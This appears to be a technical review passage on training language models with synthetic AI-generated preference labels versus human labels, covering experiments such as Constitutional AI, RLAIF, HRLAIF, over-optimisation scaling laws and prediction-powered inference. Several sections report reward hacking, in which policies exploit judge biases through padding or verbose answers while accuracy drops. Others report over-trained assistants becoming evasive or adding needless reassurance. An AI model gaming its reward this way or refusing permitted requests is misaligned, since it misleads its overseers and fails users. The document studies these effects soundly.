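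OMRA reduced the distance between synthetic and real answers by an average of 54.4 per cent across four statistics that compare the two sets of scores. The reduction was 74.9 per cent for DeepSeek and 47 to 48 per cent for each of the other models. The transfer correlation from synthetic to real answers rose from −0.073 to 0.189.

Part of the improvement came from brevity. DeepSeek's edited answers were 29 per cent shorter than its originals, and just asking it for shorter answers reduced the distance by 34 per cent. Asking for brevity and showing it a real answer at the target level reduced the distance by 57 per cent. The OMRA figures may also overstate the improvement, because the same scoring scheme selects the passages to remove and measures the result. OMRA edits only the finished text, so the model would over-explain again next time.

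### Which human signal to follow

Whether models need this correction depends on who is asked. Zhang and colleagues had 100 university students compare AI answers with real answers to the same questions and choose which they would rather like or endorse. The majority chose the unedited AI answer in 60.4 per cent of 134 pairs, but thought it looked more human than the real one in only 6.7 per cent. The majority chose the answer edited with OMRA in 67.4 per cent of 132 pairs. With so few pairs, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the students preferred the edited AI answers to the unedited ones.

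The votes suggest that models explain too much, but the students already preferred the over-explained answers to real ones. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the votes rank real answers against one another. The students only compared a real answer with an AI one, so we can't tell whether they would have ranked the real answers as the votes did.

The votes and the students' judgements also come from different situations. Users vote while browsing, and their votes depend partly on when the answer appeared, who wrote it and how the site ranked it. The students were paid to read two answers side by side, without seeing any of that information. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a measure of engagement rather than underlying preference, and warn against using OMRA to maximise engagement.

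A developer who corrected a model towards votes would make its answers more emotional and quotable, while one who used the students' choices would have much less reason to change the answers. Correction methods can't be used to determine which signal is right, because they use whichever human signal they are given as the ground truth.

### Opinion polls

Polls avoid the effects of exposure by putting the same question to a sample chosen to represent a population. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. They defined the alignment of two sets of answers, $D_1$ and $D_2$, as

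$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_1(q),D_2(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions and $N$ the number of options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose half a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, while a model always answers "a great deal". Half the answers must move one step, so alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, which is as high as 0.83 even though the model never gives the answer that half the group chose.

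Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US population than any model was. OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict internet text, had an alignment of 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.774 with liberals. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, matched both groups less well, at 0.661 and 0.721, with the larger drop for very conservative people.

OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, educated and well paid, which broadly fits the reported profile of InstructGPT's contractors. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers poorly, and almost none of the contractors were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models, so the link between raters and the models' answers is only suggestive. Telling a model which group to imitate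 modestly improved the match but didn't remove the differences between groups.

These models are long out of date, but later work has found related problems and measured them in more practical terms. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, take questions to which they already have human answers and build a confidence interval from $k$ simulated answers:

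$$\bar{y}_k \pm z\, s_k \sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

In this basic version, $\bar{y}_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of $k$ simulated answers, $z$ sets the confidence level, and $C$ widens the interval to allow for the model's errors. The researchers look for the largest $k$ at which the interval still contains the human average on nearly all the questions. In their example, 40 per cent of real people say yes, but 60 per cent of simulated people do. An interval from six simulated answers is too wide to be useful, while one from 18 or more is so narrow around 60 per cent that it excludes the true 40 per cent.

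Dividing the chosen $k$ by $C$ gives an estimate of how many real people the simulation is worth. On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of the eight models and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, each model was worth about 20 people or fewer when simulating pupils. A yes–no poll of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, and a poll of 20 has one of up to 22. More simulated answers would reduce only the noise. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may score higher.

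### Imitating particular people

To test whether simulations are accurate for individuals, not only on average, researchers build digital twins, simulated people who are each based on one real person's earlier answers. They then ask each person and their twin the same new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Its main twins used GPT-4.1 and each person's answers to more than 500 questions.

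Accuracy here is one minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
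| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding five hundred answers improved the twins' accuracy by almost nothing, but it improved the correlation more. Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can diverge. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built only from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full set of answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

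Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, and the best set-up reached 0.232. The twins' average answers were also 0.35 standard deviations away from people's, which the researchers estimate is about as accurate as polling ten people.

Reports on digital twins often give more favourable numbers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common practice of dividing a twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. In an earlier test of twins built from the data that Peng and colleagues used, accuracy was 0.72 before this adjustment and 0.88 after it. The adjustment is reasonable, since a simulation can't be expected to predict a person's inconsistency, but the adjusted score still includes accuracy that requires no knowledge of the individual.

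The latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulates 1,052 Americans with Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes, people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations based on demographics matched 60.4 per cent of people's answers, or 76 per cent of the rate at which people matched themselves. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent, so the demographic simulations covered only 5 per cent of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency.

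Accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent, or 67 per cent of the same distance, when the model had a two-hour interview and survey answers from each person. This is much better than Peng and colleagues' result, and the newer model may be only part of the reason. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes on subjects like religion and family, which a life-story interview is likely to reveal even though the researchers removed overlapping questions. Many of the 19 studies, by contrast, used unfamiliar material. The interviews and surveys brought no improvement in Park and colleagues' economic games, where people made choices for real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the information, while people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they repeated the games two weeks later. Choosing between two new chatbot answers may be more like these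 harder tests than like stating a view on religion.

Famous experiments are a poor way to check a simulation. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the classic result. The twins also tended to answer questions with correct answers more accurately than the people they imitated.

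### Too little variety

Simulated people resemble one another too closely. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A fully informed twin's answers were also closer on average to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (a difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

When simulated people vary less than real people, their preference data can exaggerate how widely an answer is preferred. If 60% of real people prefer one answer to another but 90% of simulated people do, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap rises from 0.41 to 2.2. The answer most people prefer still gets the higher reward, but a mild majority preference now looks nearly unanimous.

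Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions in simulations based on demographics. Adding interviews and surveys closed 57 per cent of the gap in variety and 60 per cent of the gap in ideological sorting, the tendency of simulated people's attitudes to line up with their politics more neatly than real people's do. The median share of the gap closed across the eight distortions was 53.5 per cent. Fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions raised the median to 69.3 per cent and accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Fine-tuning with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys gave an accuracy of only 62.2 per cent, so human answers to the same questions helped much more when the model also had detailed information about each person.

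### Errors by group and on contested questions

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Low variety in the twins' answers may explain some of this, since a twin that always answers near the middle will be closer to people who do the same. Whatever the cause, a developer who used these twins to represent the public would serve some groups worse than others.

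The simulated people's answers correlated less with real people's answers on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Many of the errors were in a consistent direction. Compared with the people they imitated, the simulated people were more inclined to think others fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.

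*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements of real-life moral dilemmas with people's. The models did worst where people were sharply divided, failing to reproduce the range of people's judgements. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did to explain their judgements. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. Without such a prompt, they tended towards the majority view, so preference data built from their answers leaves out the minority's reasons.

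## Training experiments that replace human labels with synthetic ones

Comparing synthetic labels with human verdicts shows where they differ. To find out what a model learns from those differences, researchers train it on the synthetic labels and have people judge its answers. The first large experiments favoured AI labels. In later ones, training on AI labels made answers worse under some conditions, and people sometimes still preferred those answers.

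### AI labels for harmlessness

The method began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters with human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They first gave a helpful model requests designed to draw out harmful replies, and had it criticise and rewrite each reply four times, each time against one of 16 written principles picked at random. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 requests of this kind, and another language model judged which reply better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a single reward model on these AI labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it to score the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning.

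Crowdworkers then talked to the finished assistants and chose between two models' replies at each turn, making more than 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the assistant trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The human labels were at a disadvantage in this test, though. When Anthropic collected them, it had asked workers only which reply was more harmless, and workers rewarded evasive refusals. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that dodged the question, so the human labels reflected a goal the researchers had since dropped. The two assistants also had different starting points, because only the one trained on AI labels had been through the rewriting stage. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show that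 an AI judge recognises harm better than people do, but it does show that AI labels are more practical when the goal changes, since a developer can rewrite the principles and label everything again.

### A direct comparison of AI and human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared AI and human labels more evenly. A large PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, and the human labels came from existing datasets. In both cases, the policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model. Three people then ranked the policies' answers to each prompt, or marked each answer as harmless or harmful.

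| What people judged | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies marked harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful replies. Its lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. But the human harmlessness labels came from the same Anthropic project that supplied them for Constitutional AI, so the two experiments are not independent evidence that AI labels are better for training harmlessness. Evasiveness explains less of the lead here than in Constitutional AI, since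 an evasive reply could still count as harmless.

The AI labels did this well even though the reward models trained on them were less accurate. On held-out human labels for summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels was right 74.2 per cent of the time, and the one trained on human labels was right 79.3 per cent of the time. The gap was wider for helpful replies, where the accuracies were 67.8 and 76.0 per cent.

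An even weaker judge did almost as well. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs, compared with 78.0 per cent for the large one. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained on its labels to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time. After the length adjustment, the figure was 59 per cent, the same as with the large judge. Position bias may explain this. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the small judge still chose the same position in 56 per cent of pairs. Because the procedure averages the verdicts from both orders, many of these mistakes would have cancelled into labels close to 50–50, which have little effect on the policy, instead of labels that consistently reward the wrong thing.

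The researchers also had a procedure for deciding when to stop training. For each policy, they picked four versions that scored well during training, had a language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. The win rates in the table are for the versions that passed this check, so they show little about what happens to a policy that trains for too long.

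Two less favourable results get less attention. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the length adjustment. For summaries, adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help. The policy trained on both beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. That experiment pooled the labels without using the human ones to correct the AI ones.

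Both experiments are outdated as measures of what AI judges can do, because PaLM 2 and Anthropic's 2022 models are several generations old. The experiments are still unusual in that people judged the trained policies.

### When the judge is accurate on only some prompts

An AI judge that works well on one kind of prompt can mislead training on another. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on Chinese and English prompts, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. People checked 500 of the judge's labels in each main category. Leaving out ties, the judge was right on 78 per cent of pairs for open questions, 56 per cent for mathematics and 48 per cent for multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. It tended to reward detailed and well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

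About 20 outside annotators then assessed answers to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories, without knowing which model had written each answer. They chose the answer they preferred and judged whether each was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and effective in doing what the prompt asked.

| Version of the model | Satisfactory answers | Preference win ratio against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
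| Before preference training | 62.9% | 50% |
| Early in training on AI labels | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late | 54.6% | 54.4% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new answers but found fewer of them satisfactory. Training had taught the model to explain more, which improved answers that were already right but created more chances to be wrong. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15 per cent tip, the starting model correctly gave $28.75, and the trained model won the comparison by also showing how it had worked out the tip. But when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the trained model added a commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

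With only 240 prompts, the fall by mid-training was 11 answers and could be partly due to chance. By late training, the fall had grown to 20 answers. The average score on four standard benchmarks also dropped, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Li and colleagues improved the labels by using known answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo first checked whether each response reached the right answer. A correct response beat an incorrect one, two incorrect ones tied, and the judge compared the reasoning only when both were correct. Label accuracy rose to 80 per cent for mathematics and 82 per cent for multiple choice. The benchmark average after 360 steps was 47.3, the same as before training. People found 65 per cent of the answers satisfactory, only five more answers than for the starting model.

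Correcting the labels did not improve every skill. On a test of school mathematics, the model trained on the original AI labels improved somewhat, but the one trained on the corrected labels did not. The correction seems to have prevented damage more than it improved mathematical ability.

Developers now handle much of this work separately. According to Lambert's 2026 textbook, the newest type of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked, while preference training largely covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. This separation removes from preference training some of the prompts on which an AI judge is least reliable, but it doesn't help with a factual claim inside an essay, because nobody has written down the correct answer.

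### How training enlarges a small labelling error

The formula for the best policy shows how quickly a rare labelling error can spread. Suppose 1 answer in 100 from the reference model is padded, and people choose the plain answer over the padded one 60 per cent of the time. The judge instead chooses the padded answer 60 per cent of the time, but matches people exactly on all other pairs.

If the developer draws two answers to each prompt, about 2 per cent of pairs contain one padded and one plain answer. In those pairs the judge picks the padded answer 20 percentage points too often, which affects about 4 labels in every 1,000.

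The reward model learns from these labels that padding is worth 0.41 points. Training then multiplies the odds of a padded answer by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 58 \approx 0.58$$

The odds of 0.58 to 1 mean that 37 per cent of the trained policy's answers are padded. Accurate labels would have reduced padding to about 1 answer in 5,700.

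Suppose the developer then runs another round, drawing new pairs from the trained policy and making it the new reference model. The policy now pads more of its answers, so almost half the pairs contain one padded and one plain answer. The judge overrates padded answers no more than before, but it now gets about 9 per cent of labels wrong instead of 0.4 per cent. Training again multiplies the odds of a padded answer by 58, and 97 per cent of answers end up padded.

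Real policies show traces of this process. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained assistants became too harsh, or added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such assistant rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the trained policies often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces, which the researchers deleted before showing the summaries to people.

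Less confident labels can limit the damage. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before its verdict, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them became more extreme. Forcing every label into the range from 40 to 60 per cent worked better. A possible reason is that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99 per cent implies a reward gap of 4.6 and a label of 60 per cent implies a gap of only 0.41, so a wrong label at 60 per cent affects the reward about a tenth as much. But this also weakens the correct labels, and a weakened bias can still grow over a long training run.

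### Over-optimisation curves

The padding example concerns a biased judge, but over-optimisation also occurs when the labels contain no bias. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for humans and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, then optimised against a proxy while also scoring the same answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

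They measured how far optimisation had gone by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The formula on the left applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and the formula on the right applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$, which differ between the two methods, describe how fast the gold score first improves and how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. In the best-of-$n$ curve, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, $d = a/b$.

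Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model worked much like early stopping, and it didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from that model.

Since the gold model produced all the labels, its score fell only because of what the proxies had failed to learn from a limited sample. A biased judge would add a further loss. Because no people took part, a developer can't use the curves to decide how far to train a policy meant to please people.

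*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023) compared training on human labels with training on synthetic ones. It simulated human annotators by combining verdicts from several prompts and OpenAI models, then flipping a quarter of the training labels at random. With labels from either people or these simulated annotators, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as training continued. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and no added noise, the win rate didn't fall. A consistent judge is easier for a reward model to imitate, so the policy can be trained further before the reward model's mistakes matter.

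But GPT-4 also judged the result in that test, so a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4's biases would have kept winning. In the HRLAIF experiment, which used one consistent AI judge, people evaluated the outcome. The reward kept rising while the share of satisfactory answers fell, a decline that a test judged by the same AI can miss. The result also qualifies the single curve of Gao and colleagues, because human satisfaction was already falling while human preference was still rising. A developer who had stopped training at the peak of human preference would have stopped too late to preserve accuracy.

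Using human labels does not by itself prevent an assistant from becoming less harmless during reinforcement learning. In the Constitutional AI experiment, crowdworkers rated both assistants trained only on human labels as less harmless towards the end of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that one had become more willing to help with dangerous requests and the other more evasive. In 2026, Lambert still describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective", regardless of who supplied the labels.

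### Whether the gains come from the feedback

A policy can improve after training on AI labels because it learned something from them or because its starting point was unnecessarily poor. Many open models learned to answer questions from text written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when GPT-4 writes the original answers too.

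The researchers used the same prompts for every method and tested several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For most models, fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, followed by DPO on AI labels for the rest, raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without preference training, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and labeled the pairs, the labels added little or nothing. Results with Claude in both roles were similar.

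Sharma and colleagues set up an artificial problem with 100 possible answers. A weak student mostly gives answers ranked around the 40th percentile, and a strong teacher gives ones around the 80th. Training the student on 500,000 perfectly labelled pairs of its own answers works less well than training it to copy 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The labels can only make the student favour answers that appear in the pairs, and it rarely produces a very good one.

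In this study, GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and judged the trained models, using the same prompt, with no human evaluation. This should have favoured preference training, which directly optimises for the judge's preferences, so its poor results are more surprising. But some of the advantage of fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers could come from GPT-4 favouring text that resembles its own. In the *Preference Leakage* experiments, judges showed a much stronger bias towards students fine-tuned on the judges' own answers than towards students trained with DPO on their labels.

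*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also gives evidence that AI feedback can help even when the judge is no better than the model that wrote the initial answers. In one version of the experiment, a small PaLM 2 model scored replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and those scores were used to train a copy of the same model. People preferred the trained copy's replies to the original's 66 per cent of the time. The judge had no knowledge that the copy lacked, so the training must have helped the copy make better use of abilities it already had.

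How much a model gains also depends on the model itself. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on pairs built around either the model's own answers or the other model's, then compared the results with an older OpenAI model. Mistral won 71.1 per cent of comparisons after training on its own pairs and 68.5 per cent after training on Llama's, while Llama won 45.0 per cent with its own pairs and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's. An experiment on one base model is therefore weak evidence about what the same labels would do for another.

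These results concern only AI labels. People find it much easier to choose a good answer than to write one, so human preferences can add something that human-written examples lack. It is not obvious that language models also find choosing easier than writing. Lambert notes that many early papers tried to approximate preference training with limited fine-tuning on examples, and that later work has repeatedly found preference training hard to omit.

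### Pairs built without an AI judge

Another way to avoid a judge's mistakes is to create pairs of answers whose order is known in advance. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write one answer, chooses at random whether the second should be better or worse, and then tells the model to improve or spoil the first. For a summary, the instruction might be to reduce its coverage and accuracy.

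Their analysis compares how often a labelled pair appears in synthetic data and in human data:

$$w = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, \text{label})}{P_{\text{human}}(x, y_1, y_2, \text{label})}$$

A weight of 1 means that a pair with a given label is as common in the synthetic data as in human data. Suppose 95 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge reverses 20 per cent of verdicts at random. The label "B is better" then appears 23 per cent of the time instead of 5, giving it a weight of 4.6. Writing an answer to fit the label should avoid most such reversals. However, a deliberately spoiled answer may be unlike anything the policy would write, which also moves the weight away from 1. Shen and colleagues report that the trade-off was worthwhile on three datasets with four kinds of reward model, although the reference labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from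 GPT-4.

An even simpler method is to take answers from two models of different ability and assume that the stronger model's answer is better. Shen and colleagues trace this to a 2023 method called ALMoST. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues tried it with two weak models. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs. On 11 benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data relied on much stronger models, including GPT-4o.

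They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair, even if copying the better answer would make it worse. DPO suits this because it trains on the contrast between two answers. Their work also qualifies the finding of Sharma and colleagues. Copying works well when a much stronger teacher is available, but without one, the contrast between weak answers can still help. The evidence comes from benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge, and only people's judgments could show whether they like the result. As with the goldfish poems, training also rewards any other consistent difference within the pairs.

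Other methods use a limited set of human labels to generate synthetic ones. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) trains a preference model on human pairs, samples 64 answers from the policy for each new prompt, and pairs the answers the preference model ranks highest and lowest. It then trains a new reward model on the original and synthetic pairs together. Choosing the extremes makes the label more likely to be right than choosing two answers at random.

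Pace and colleagues prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never more than $\epsilon$ from the true ones, the label on such a pair is right with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$ as the number of answers grows. An error of at most 10 percentage points would therefore guarantee at least 80 per cent accuracy. However, the condition has to hold for every pair, and preference models tend to fail on unusual answers. If the model wrongly gives one strange answer in 64 the highest score, this procedure will label it the winner.

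The experiments trained the starting preference model on half of the available human pairs, then compared adding synthetic West-of-N pairs with adding the other half. The synthetic pairs improved reward models at least as much as the remaining human labels did. They raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 per cent, while *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had found a gain of about 1 per cent from doubling the human data. Synthetic pairs have the advantage of coming from the policy that the reward model will score. The comparison also favours them because tens of thousands of human labels were already in use, so another batch added little. With only a few hundred labels, a second human batch might help much more, and the starting preference model would be worse at choosing pairs. On the summarisation and dialogue data, the accuracy figures come from held-out human labels, but models judged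 the trained policies.

LENS starts with far fewer human labels and generates no new text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, took 1,000 human-labelled pairs and converted each answer into an embedding, the list of numbers Llama 3.1 8B uses to represent it internally. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these embeddings, then added random noise to the compressed versions and reconstructed those to produce new embeddings. Each new embedding kept the label of the answer it came from, and they trained a small reward model on the enlarged set.

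Tao and colleagues prove that the noise and the restoration errors can reduce the reward gap within a pair only by a bounded amount, so a clear preference stays in the right order if both are small. They report that their method produces better reward models than methods that generate text, using a generator that is 18 times as fast and has 1/16,000 as many parameters. The synthetic answers exist only as numbers, so they can train this kind of reward model but not a policy through DPO.

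LENS and West-of-N extend human labels by assuming that the preferences people expressed in the sample also hold for new answers. In LENS, the new answers are close variations on the originals, so the assumption is fairly safe, but they add no information about kinds of answer that the 1,000 pairs left out. West-of-N draws new answers from the policy, so it can cover more kinds of answer but may label them wrongly.

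## Statistical theory of what a small human sample can correct

A double-labelled sample can correct AI labels without the assumption behind LENS and West-of-N, as long as the pairs people label are chosen at random. Statisticians developed the method for estimating an average, such as how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, which is a simpler task than training. Their theory gives the improvement in that estimate from each extra human or AI label.

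### Removing the bias

The basic correction subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a sample that people also labelled, from its overall rate. Suppose a developer's AI judge prefers a new model's answer to the old model's in 62 per cent of 10,000 random pairs. On another 200 random pairs, the judge picks the new model's answer 60 per cent of the time and people pick it 52 per cent, so the corrected estimate is 62 − (60 − 52) = 54 per cent.

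This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and others introduced under that name in 2023. Let $a$ be the AI label and $h$ the human label, each equal to 1 if it favours the new model and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pairs in the large set and $n$ in the double-labelled sample, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - a_j)$$

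On average over many random draws, the first term equals the judge's true rate of picking the new model, and the second equals people's true rate minus the judge's. Adding them cancels the judge's rate and leaves people's rate. The result is therefore right on average for any judge, even one that always prefers the worse answer.

The judge's error cancels only if the sampling is random and both sets of pairs come from the same source. If the 200 pairs come from last month's model, the judge's error on them may differ from its error on the large set.

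### What the AI labels add

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. The usual measure of this risk is the variance, the average squared distance from the truth. The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-a)}{n}$$

The variance of the estimate would be $\operatorname{Var}(h)/n$ with the human labels alone. The large AI-labeled set makes its own contribution to the variance tiny, so the AI labels help only if $h-a$ varies less than $h$.

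Suppose that the judge and the people disagree on 25 per cent of the 200 pairs. The 8-point gap then means that only the judge chose the new model on 33 pairs, and only the people chose it on 17. The variance of $h-a$ is 0.25 − 0.08² = 0.2436, while the variance of the human labels is 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2496. After adding the small variance from the large set, the plain correction is about as precise as 201 human labels, so the more than 10,000 AI labels add the equivalent of about one human label.

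*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), which applies the method to written messages, makes the same point: the ordinary correction removes bias but doesn't guarantee better precision. The remedy is to give the AI labels a weight, $\lambda$. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{a}_N - \bar{a}_n)$$

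where $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{a}_n$ are the human and AI averages on the double-labelled sample and $\bar{a}_N$ is the AI average on the large set. Written this way, the method starts from the human result, 52 per cent. The judge liked the new model slightly less in the sample than in the large set (60 per cent against 62), which suggests that the 200 pairs were a little unlucky for the new model, so the estimate moves up. The judge's constant lean towards the new model has no effect, because it is in both averages.

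*PPI++* (2023) gives the general version. A weight of 0 ignores the AI labels, a weight of 1 is the plain correction, and any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. In large samples, choosing the weight from the data gives an estimate at least as precise as the human labels alone. For an average, the weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,a)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

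In the example, people and the judge both choose the new model on 87 of the 200 pairs, or 43.5 per cent. If their choices were independent, both would choose it on 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2 per cent of pairs, so the covariance is 0.435 − 0.312 = 0.123. The best weight is 0.123 / (1.02 × 0.24) = 0.50, and the estimate is 52 + 0.50 × 2 = 53 per cent. Apart from the small effect of the large set's size, the plain correction improves on human labels alone only when the best weight is above one half, so it gained almost nothing here.

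The value of the AI labels depends on their correlation with the human ones, $\rho$, which is 0.123 / √(0.2496 × 0.24) = 0.50. With the best weight, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2/(1+n/N)}$$

With unlimited AI labels, this approaches $n/(1-\rho^2)$. The table compares the example with one where the judge has the same 8-point bias but disagrees with people on only 10 per cent of pairs.

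| | 25% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the new model | 87 pairs | 102 pairs |
| Only the judge does | 33 pairs | 18 pairs |
| Only the person does | 17 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Neither does | 63 pairs | 78 pairs |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Worth of 200 human labels, plain correction | 201 | 507 |
| Best weight, 10,000 AI labels | 266 | 558 |
| Best weight, unlimited AI labels | 268 | 579 |

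Adding more AI labels soon brings little benefit. In the first case, 1,000 AI labels with the best weight make the human sample as informative as 253 human labels alone. The next 9,000 add the equivalent of 13 human labels, and any number beyond that would add at most 2. The developer still can't tell which model people prefer. The margin of error is about 6.9 percentage points with the human labels alone and 6.0 with the AI labels added at the best weight, so an estimate of 53 per cent is compatible with the old model being better. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 450 human labels with the AI labels, or 600 without them.

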